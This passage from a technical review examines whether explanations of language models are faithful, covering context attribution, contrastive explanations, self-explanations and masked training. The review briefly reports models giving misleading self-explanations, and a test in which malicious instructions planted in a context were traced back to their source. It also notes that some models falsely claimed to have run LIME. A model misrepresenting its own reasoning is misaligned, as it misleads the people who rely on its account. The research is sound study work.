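Lyu and colleagues sort the existing tests into six kinds. These check whether a method satisfies formal axioms, whether its explanations predict the model's behaviour, whether they are stable, what happens when someone alters the input, whether they recover reasoning that is already known, and what people think of them. Lyu and colleagues do not accept stability or human approval as evidence of faithfulness.

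All four tests have limits. Axioms can rule out bad methods, but a method that satisfies them may still be unfaithful. A faithful explanation must predict the model's behaviour, but an unfaithful one can too, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Altered inputs may be out-of-distribution. Comparing explanations with known reasoning is the clearest test, but researchers usually know the model's reasoning only on artificial tasks or when they have planted the evidence, and a method that succeeds there may fail on the subtler evidence in real data. Lyu and colleagues also warn that the field has not settled on one test, so two papers that report "faithfulness" may have measured different things.

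## Explaining text that a model generates

The methods described so far explain a single number, such as the logit of a class, and Sarpong and Commey define their notation for this case. A chatbot answers a question with many tokens, picking each in turn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A developer therefore has to decide which part of the output to explain before scoring the input.

### Choosing the output and the unit of input

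A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Let $C$ be the documents supplied with a question $Q$, and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ the tokens of the answer $R$. The log-probability of the whole answer is then a sum:

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

A developer can explain one term of the sum, all of them, or only the terms that belong to one sentence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses the example of a report on an American football game and the question of how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. The model answered 21 yards, which was correct. Suppose the answer consisted of just two tokens, "21" and "yards", with these probabilities:

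| Input | "21" | "yards", after "21" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| Report without the sentence on that kick | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.088 |

Deleting the sentence lowers the log-probability of the answer by 2.3, and the whole drop comes from the first token. The deletion doesn't change the probability of "yards", because the model can predict that word from the question and the "21" it has already written.

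The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model repeats itself. The real answer later listed all three of Rackers' field goals, including the 21-yard one. By then the model could copy "21" from its own first sentence, so deleting the source might barely change the probability of the second "21". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores a selected statement this way, keeping everything the model wrote before it. Such a score measures only a passage's direct effect, not any effect it has through earlier parts of the answer.

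This matters most for models that write out long "thoughts" before they answer, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* also scores the sentences of those thoughts as sources of the final answer. A developer could trace the important thoughts back to the documents in a second step, but the two sets of scores are not guaranteed to combine into the total effect of a document.

Log-probability also depends on the exact wording of the answer. If deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to answer "His shortest was 21 yards" than "21 yards", the deleted sentence gets a positive score even though both answers have the same content.

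Explaining why a model gave an answer does not show whether the answer is correct, since a model can give a false answer a high probability. When developers know the right answer, they can explain the difference in log-probability between it and the model's answer. When they don't, attribution can still help them judge whether the model is right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences for an answer and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On two datasets, with 1,000 questions from each, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the full context.

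The input unit can be a token, a sentence or a document. Larger units give less precise explanations, but deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, so the out-of-distribution problem is probably milder than it is with single words.

The choice also affects the amount of computation. Running the model once on the documents and the finished answer gives the probability of every answer token, so the number of runs needed for deletion grows with the number of input units, not with the number of answer tokens to be explained. With gradients, one backward pass scores every input token, but only for one output number, so explaining 200 answer tokens separately takes 200 backward passes.

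### Why this token and not that one

The next token in a text has to satisfy several conditions. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) discuss the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

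Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between two logits. If $q(y_t\mid x)$ is the logit of the target token and $q(y_f\mid x)$ that of an alternative, the foil, then contrastive gradient times input is

$$S^*_i=x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}\big[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\big]$$

They make the same substitution in the gradient norm and in leave-one-out.

The softmax is another reason to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. An explanation of one logit can assign importance to a word that raises all the logits by the same amount, even though this changes no probability. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels this shared increase and leaves $\log(p_t/p_f)$, the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

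Suppose gradient times input gives three of the words these scores:

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "dog" | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| "from" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Yin and Neubig report that when GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", "from" ranks first in the explanation of each candidate word's logit, but "dog" explains the preference for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" explains the preference over "walking". To explain such a preference with the gradient norm, one has to subtract the two logits' gradients before taking the norm. For example, gradients of (5, 1) and (5, −1) both have an L1 norm of 6, so subtracting the norms gives 0, while the norm of the difference is 2.

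To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, ordinary explanations did not always identify such decisive words better than random scores did. Contrastive explanations beat random scores in most cases, and their advantage over ordinary ones was largest when the decisive word was far from the predicted one. Like the verb test of Arras and colleagues, this test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines which form is grammatical.

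A user study avoids that assumption. Ten graduate students saw a text and two candidate tokens and guessed which one GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. Making leave-one-out contrastive raised accuracy from 63.1 to 64.6 per cent. Yin and Neubig call the improvement from contrast significant, but it is about 1.5 percentage points.

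The foil is like a baseline for the output, and someone has to choose it. A developer who worries about gender bias would compare "he" with "she". Yin and Neubig also grouped 10,000 possible foils by which input words influenced the model's choice between each foil and a target. For the target "he", female pronouns formed their own group, and GPT-2 often relied on names such as "Veronica" to choose between genders. When it chose the wrong pronoun, a gender-neutral name often influenced the choice.

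### Tracing an answer to passages of its context

Systems that search for documents before answering need a way to identify which passages led to a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these passages from those that support the statement. If a model misreads the football report and gives 27 yards as the shortest field goal, the sentence about the 27-yard kick led to the error but does not support the claim. A search for causes would find that sentence, even though a search for support might find nothing.

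ContextCite, their method, works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw random subsets in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model to these values, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and use each sentence's weight as its score.

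This is essentially LIME applied to sentences, without the extra weight for texts close to the original. One example used 32 subsets for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the penalty makes it possible when only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that often only a few did, counting a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. An answer that drew on dozens of sentences would need more subsets.

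The researchers tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. Using 32 subsets of the context, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norms and semantic similarity. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. These tests delete sentences, so they favour methods that learn from deletion. More independent support comes from a test in which the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context. When the attack changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

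Each new answer still requires its own set of deletions. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does this work once per model. It measures how much attention each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) pays to a source while the model writes the answer, and then calculates

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $i$, averaged over the answer. AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ on a set of training examples by predicting the effects of random deletions. In the football example, one head attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. A plain average over heads mixes the useful heads with the rest.

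AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for each answer, with a fraction of the computation. It also avoids much of the dispute over attention, because it uses attention weights only to predict the effects of deletion, and researchers can check those predictions. Because it predicts those effects, it also shares the weaknesses of deletion.

One of these becomes serious when the documents contain facts that the model learned in training. If the context states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, deleting that sentence hardly lowers the probability of "Canberra". Cohen-Wang and colleagues take an answer without attributed sources as a sign that the model relied on its own knowledge. But the sentence and the stored knowledge may be redundant, like the two words of praise in the film review, so a score of zero shows only that the model could have produced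 the answer without the sentence, not that it didn't use it.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests context attribution methods on a benchmark that labels whether knowledge came from the context or from the model's weights. Existing methods failed when the context and the weights overlapped, and all of them were near chance at telling the two sources apart. Consistent rankings did not mean that the attribution was faithful. A citation tool built on these methods can therefore show what would change an answer, but it can't reliably show where the model got the answer.

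### When the interface returns only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, and AT2 needs the attention weights. Many commercial interfaces provide neither. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's written answers and a separate program that turns text into embeddings.

The method replaces one token of the prompt with a close neighbour in embedding space. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing two single answers would be misleading. The researchers instead collect many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, embed them all, and compare the two groups by their energy distance:

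$$E=2A-B-C$$

$A$ is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, $B$ is the average distance within the original group, and $C$ is the average distance within the altered group. If these averages are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, then $E$ is 0.18. If $A$ is instead 0.11 and the others stay the same, $E$ is zero, and the swap made no difference beyond the model's usual variation. Because the comparison uses embeddings, rewording an answer without changing its meaning should have little effect on $E$.

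These scores measure sensitivity, as plain gradients do. Replacing "best" with "finest" in the film review probably wouldn't change a model's prediction, so "best" would score near zero even if the prediction depended on it. Replacing a word that has no near-synonym with a neighbour is also a larger change, so the word may score higher for that reason alone.

Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt for seven models and calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair of models. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with an average of about 0.15. They cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of similar models that agree better, but their correlation was only 0.14, and ten of the other twenty pairs had higher correlations.

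The comparison is weak evidence that the models rely on different words, because it apparently used a clinical prompt for which none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect in the researchers' own example. If most of the true effects are close to zero, the rankings are mostly noise, and even two runs on the same model might correlate poorly. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also fluctuated until the number of sampled answers was large. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis on one model before comparing several.

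Access and cost separate the methods more clearly than their published scores do:

| Method | Access needed | Work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradient | Weights | One backward pass per pair of tokens |
| Leave-one-out, 98 sentences | Probabilities | 99 runs |
| ContextCite, 98 sentences | Probabilities | About 32 runs |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Almost none after training |
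| Swaps of neighbouring tokens | Text | 5,000 answers for 50 tokens, 5 neighbours each and 20 samples per swap |
| Self-explanation | Text | A few extra sentences of output |

### Asking the model to explain itself

A self-explanation is by far the easiest kind of explanation to obtain, and anyone can read it. However, the model generates it the same way as any other text, so it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

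*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient and guesses the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the first model answers differently for the second patient because of age, a faithful explanation of its first answer should have mentioned age.

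The similar cases came from the same dataset and differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids the strange texts that result from deleting or inserting words. The researchers collected 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects including medicine, income and moral dilemmas. They then calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

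If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they eliminate 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33 per cent.

All 18 models tested, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied widely by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

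About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to make the car swerve into the men.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

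| Family | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues interpret the consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems reasonable, but explanations borrowed from other models provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, although those models had no access to the first model's computation. Most of the benefit apparently comes from a good account of how a language model would approach the task. For some models, the remaining advantage may come partly from access to their own written reasoning.

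### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter task. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B for a decision, a score for each feature, and a counterfactual, meaning a changed pair of records that would reverse the decision. They then gave the changed records back to the model and counted the counterfactual as valid if the decision reversed.

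Across ten datasets, 63 to 81 per cent of the models' own counterfactuals were valid when the edits changed whole fields, such as a title or price, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for post-hoc methods and a hybrid method. Post-hoc feature scores also did better than the models' own scores on a deletion test. The models' own scores often changed with the style of the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the feature rankings from two prompts often had a Kendall's tau between 0 and 0.5.

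The comparison between post-hoc counterfactuals and self-explanations is uneven, because the post-hoc methods can test their edits on the model. CERTA, which scored 100 per cent throughout, copies values from other records and queries the model until the decision reverses, while a self-explanation is a single attempt without feedback. The result still matters in practice, since a user who needs an edit that works should search for one and test it.

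The researchers also prompted the models to explain how they had calculated their feature scores. None of the models had run a formal attribution method. ChatGPT-5 usually described its scores as the output of LIME and quoted the formulas, but sometimes described them as illustrative placeholders. Llama's explanations varied from one record to the next. Claude described its method as a rule of thumb inspired by LIME, not a run of the algorithm itself.

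The hybrid method, Ellmer, uses self-explanations as hints. It collects the features that a model names most often under three prompts, and a post-hoc method then searches only those features. Its results nearly matched those of the full search. The paper's abstract reports a reduction in computation of up to a factor of ten, while its results section reports a factor of ten to a hundred.

### Why the two results are compatible

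Mayne and colleagues compare an explanation with no explanation, while Teofili and colleagues compare an explanation with a search. An explanation can be much better than nothing and still worse than a search. In the numerical example with a gain of 33 per cent, the predictors are still wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

The tasks also require different levels of precision. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants who earn less than 45,000 and explains a rejection by citing low income. This explanation helps an observer predict that the model will accept a similar applicant who earns 80,000. But if the model then gives 40,000 as an income that would reverse its decision, that counterfactual is invalid, even though the explanation named the right feature.

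Neither experiment shows which kind of explanation is better overall. Mayne and colleagues did not give their predictors heat maps or post-hoc counterfactuals, and Teofili and colleagues did not test whether prose explanations help people predict a model's decisions. Both studies also concern yes-or-no decisions. Mayne and colleagues describe extending the work to freely written answers as an open problem, and caution that a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning might behave differently.

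### Do existing tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, for three reasons. A language model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. A missing comma can change its output, so inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar for the model. And it may answer from stored knowledge, in which case deleting the words that an explanation cites doesn't change the answer.

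The first two problems add noise, which researchers can measure. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the highest gain a perfect predictor could achieve despite the randomness. The limit was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, while the measured gains were about 35 per cent for both. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall. Their conclusions also held when they varied the prompts.

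A better objection to deletion tests is that a model may answer from stored knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, and the model gives the same answer without them, one can take this as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Sometimes that is right, but the words and the stored knowledge may each be enough to produce the answer, as in the example of Canberra. The objection has little force against prediction tests that use real, complete cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave such tests out of their discussion, on the grounds that they derive from faithfulness and plausibility.

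Prediction tests have a different weakness. Lyu and colleagues argued that an unfaithful explanation can also predict a model's behaviour, and the success of borrowed explanations shows this. A low gain is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than a high gain is for it. Still, the small advantage of a model's own explanations is evidence against at least the absolute form of Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that language models lack access to the processes behind their answers.

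Which explanations pass also depends on the test. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness measures to select self-explanations as prompt examples, and found that the explanations rated faithful could differ substantially between the two measures. Selecting the most faithful examples improved accuracy only slightly on average, and sometimes reduced it.

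Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also evaluate actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers still need to test faithfulness. But they also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess, and faithfulness matters less for that purpose. A doctor can check a model's arguments for two diagnoses against the patient's records, whether or not those arguments produced the model's answer. This does not help an auditor who needs the model's actual reasons.

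## Training models so that their explanations can be checked

To score a word, a post-hoc method has to estimate what the model would do without it. Ordinary training doesn't prepare the model for missing words, because it learns the task only from complete texts. The method must therefore assume how to represent a missing word, either by choosing a baseline or by deleting the word and assuming that the model can handle the incomplete text.

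Even models pretrained with masked tokens lose much of their ability to handle them. Pretraining usually masks only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens, while deletion tests mask up to 100 per cent, and fine-tuning on complete texts may undo what the model learned about masks. When every token is masked, only the length of the text is left, and a classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reports that RoBERTa did worse than this after ordinary fine-tuning.

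*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends this diagnosis to explanations in general. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing in it makes a gradient predict the effect of removing a word, or makes a model's written reasoning reflect its computation. On this view, developers have to train the model so that people can check explanations of it, because a better formula for producing explanations is not enough.

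### Fine-tuning on masked texts

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* proposes masked fine-tuning, which requires only a small change to ordinary fine-tuning. The program leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent, masks that share of the tokens at random and keeps the label. At a rate of 50 per cent, the film review might become "the _ 's best _ _ unpredictable _", still labelled positive. Hase and colleagues had used a few fixed shares of tokens, whereas this method covers the full range.

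Random masks also give the model's output on an incomplete text a definite meaning. Let $x_S$ be the text with only the tokens in set $S$ visible. The training loss is lowest when

$$f(y\mid x_S)=P(y\mid x_S)$$

where $P(y\mid x_S)$ is the share of texts with label $y$ among all texts that fit the visible words. Suppose that 80 per cent of the reviews that fit "the year 's _ and most unpredictable comedy" are positive. The ideal output is then 0.80, so if the full review gets 0.91, "best" scores 0.11. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text in nearly the same way. However, as with input marginalization, a word that the rest of the sentence gives away would still score close to zero.

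Fine-tuning two sizes of RoBERTa with this method on 16 classification datasets did not lower accuracy on complete texts, and on some tasks raised it. Training only on masked texts lowered accuracy, so the unmasked half of the batch is necessary. The method needs roughly twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial reasoning tasks the larger model sometimes failed to converge.

Nobody knows how accurate a classifier should be on half-masked texts, so accuracy can't show whether such texts are still out-of-distribution. The researchers therefore added a statistical test. They ran randomly masked validation texts through the model and recorded how each number in its internal embeddings was distributed. They then masked test texts according to an explanation and calculated a p-value for each number, the probability of a value at least as extreme. Simes's method, one of two that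 they used to combine p-values, sorts $n$ of them from smallest to largest and takes

$$p=\min_i\frac{n\,p_{(i)}}{i}$$

For p-values of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.06, 0.45 and 0.60. The result is 0.06, which is too high to reject the text at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Only models with masked fine-tuning passed the test consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the texts are in-distribution, since the test may miss a difference. The test also wrongly rejected fully masked texts on a few datasets where the model handled them well.

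### Measuring faithfulness on the same model

With such a model, the researchers can mask the top-ranked tokens, recalculate the scores, mask more tokens, and compare the fall in performance with that from random masking. Recursive ROAR does the same but trains a new model at every step. Masking without retraining tests the same model that made the prediction, which removes the most serious objection to ROAR. The table gives the area between the two performance curves for RoBERTa-base, in per cent and on the same scale as the earlier Recursive ROAR results. "Unsigned" means that the researchers ranked tokens by the absolute size of their scores.

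| Method | SST-2 | bAbI, task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Direct search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Signed rankings can score above 100 because they remove the words that support a label first and leave the words that oppose it, so performance falls below its level on fully masked text. The researchers conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful, but on SST-2 much of their lead depends on the sign. Among unsigned rankings, leave-one-out beats integrated gradients by less than 10 points on SST-2 and scores slightly lower on the bAbI task.

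The last row is Zhou and Shah's beam search. After masked fine-tuning, it is much less able to score well by finding strange inputs that confuse the model, though it still optimizes the same score used to evaluate it.

Masked fine-tuning has also not been proven to make explanations more faithful. The researchers could not run the same test on an ordinary model, because masked texts would have been out-of-distribution for it. The gradient norm scored 26.1 on SST-2 under Recursive ROAR and 40.4 in this test, but the scores come from different models and different tests.

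### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* moves masking from fine-tuning to pretraining. The paper comes from Guide Labs, whose team includes Andreas Madsen, the lead author of the work on masked fine-tuning. The company builds interpretable models and offers the paper's model, Steerling-8B, to users, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that post-hoc methods are inadequate. Its claims need checking with that in mind.

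Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. At each training step, the program draws a noise level $t$, masks each token with probability $t$, and has the model predict the hidden tokens. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $x_t$ the masked text, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p(x^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

The model generates text by starting with a block of 64 masks, filling in the position where its prediction has the highest confidence, and repeating this until the block is complete. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs masked words in both the users' prompts and the answers, so that the model would also learn to handle prompts with missing words.

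A concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that produces logits. Guide Labs first built a library of over 33,000 topics and styles, such as Mediterranean cuisine or a formal tone, and trained an annotation model to label the training texts with them. The layer then splits the transformer's output vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its vector. The second sum covers about three times as many unnamed concepts, which emerge during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The logit of token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so it splits in the same way, and concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y$.

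Guide Labs defines a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ the predicted one, then for some tolerance $\xi$,

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$$

The second condition, validity, requires that training included the altered inputs or otherwise prepared the model for them. Suppose an explanation predicts that masking "best" will lower a logit by 0.75, and the actual drop is 0.8. Agreement holds for a tolerance of 0.1, and validity holds if the model was trained on masked texts. The definition is useful because it distinguishes a wrong score from a meaningless test, which ordinary deletion experiments do not.

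### Whether Steerling-8B meets these conditions

The exactness of the split into concepts is weak evidence on its own. Because the remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over, the three parts would add up to $h$ for any list of concepts, even random vectors. How much the model relies on the named concepts is what matters. Training encourages this reliance by sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the annotated ones and by randomly dropping the remainder. Guide Labs considered removing the remainder but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

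According to Guide Labs, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the base model's output. The metric adds up absolute contributions:

$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|+|\text{remainder}|}$$

Suppose a logit of 2 consists of 5 from named concepts, −4 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. The metric is then 9/10, even though the remainder is half of the logit. The metric also counts the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person could interpret.

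Word scores have a more basic problem. The paper defines a token's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token, which is leave-one-out, but Guide Labs calculates the score using integrated gradients along the line from the mask's embedding to the token's. The model was trained only on the two ends of this line, although Guide Labs describes the line as a path of states that the model was trained on. During training, each position holds either a token or a mask, never a blend, and none of the training losses covers the points in between, which are not valid by the paper's own definition.

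A small example shows why this matters. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when "best" and "unpredictable" are visible and 0 when they are masked, and compare two models:

$$f_A=x_1^3x_2\qquad f_B=x_1x_2^3$$

Models A and B both output 1 when "best" and "unpredictable" are both visible and 0 otherwise, so training on masked texts cannot distinguish the two models. Integrated gradients from the mask give "best" and "unpredictable" scores of 3/4 and 1/4 in model A, but 1/4 and 3/4 in model B. The scores differ because they also depend on how each model behaves on inputs partway between a word and the mask, while masked training only determines its outputs when each word is either visible or masked. Leave-one-out gives both words a score of 1 in both models.

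This example moves both words along the path together. The paper's formula could also mean that only one word moves while the others stay fixed. The blends would then do no harm, because the scores would match leave-one-out scores, as they do for sequential integrated gradients. But one extra run with a real mask would give each score exactly.

The paper's four interpretability metrics measure whether the concept layer detects the right concepts, keeps named and unnamed ones separate, supplies most of the output, and gives each concept a vector that points to related words. None of them compares word scores with the effect of actually masking words, so they don't test the agreement condition for word scores. A developer who uses Steerling-8B can make that comparison by masking the words one at a time, or use the masking results themselves as the explanation.

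Guide Labs' steering experiments give a reason to doubt that a model can handle states it wasn't trained on. Steering adds a concept's vector to the model's internal activations to push the text towards that concept. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them, which Guide Labs attributes to the lack of such injections in training. In a matched comparison, short training phases with injected concepts raised the quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2 and the presence of the target concept from 1.21 to 1.24. The model may likewise fail to handle half-masked embeddings unless it is trained on them.

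### What the built-in structure costs

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. This fits the base model's average of 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with a mean of 57.8 per cent for six models of similar size. Those six models all date from early 2025 or before, and range from 48.2 per cent for Llama 2 to 67.3 per cent for OLMo 2. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of 45.4 per cent for five other models.

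These comparisons don't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in training data and design. Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute, and found no sign that the layer reduces performance more as scale increases. But it compared autoregressive models only with each other, and likewise diffusion models, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of switching to masked diffusion, which gives word scores a trained baseline.

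Heavy masking harmed the model. As the typical masking rate rose towards 80 per cent during pretraining, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. Guide Labs then continued training from the same checkpoint with two masking schedules. The score rose to 41.6 per cent with masking rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, but reached only 28.0 per cent with rates centred on 80 per cent. So a developer can have a trained baseline without this loss by choosing the masking schedule carefully.

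### Training a model to explain itself

Another line of research trains models to explain their own behaviour in words. Mayne and colleagues found that, without such training, models' self-explanations help people predict their behaviour but are sometimes badly misleading.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used leave-one-out to create explanations for training. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with a redaction marker and picked the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own answer. They used this word to create three kinds of explanation: the word itself, the text with the word blacked out, and the text with the word swapped for a substitute meant to reverse the answer. They then fine-tuned two versions of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2, on 50,000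 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of the model's original training examples.

An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text according to that explanation changed the model's answer. The table gives the share of faithful explanations for the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Task | Name the word | Black out the word | Reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.303 → 0.595 |
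| Natural language inference | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.243 → 0.192 |
| News topics | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.149 → 0.265 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Seven of the nine scores rose. Training on the correct labels instead of the explanations brought no comparable improvement, so the gains came from the explanations. When Doi and colleagues let the model name any number of words, the share for sentiment rose from 0.234 to 0.435, although the model had been trained only with single words. They also report that training in one style of explanation improved the others.

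The scores look low partly because the test is strict. On sentiment, even the explanations used as this model's training targets were faithful only 30 per cent of the time, since removing one word often leaves enough evidence for the same answer. The model did learn to report which word leave-one-out would rank highest, but like leave-one-out, it can miss redundant words.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning instead. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to help. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wants the credit. A faithful explanation should then mention "secretly", but should leave the word out if the answer stays the same. The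 model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers evaluated the result with a correlation between influence and mention. Let $a$ be the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $b$ the influential ones they omit, $c$ the harmless ones they mention and $d$ the harmless ones they omit:

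$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

With 50 influential and 50 harmless insertions, a model that mentions 40 influential ones and 10 harmless ones scores 0.6. A model that mentions insertions regardless of their influence scores about zero.

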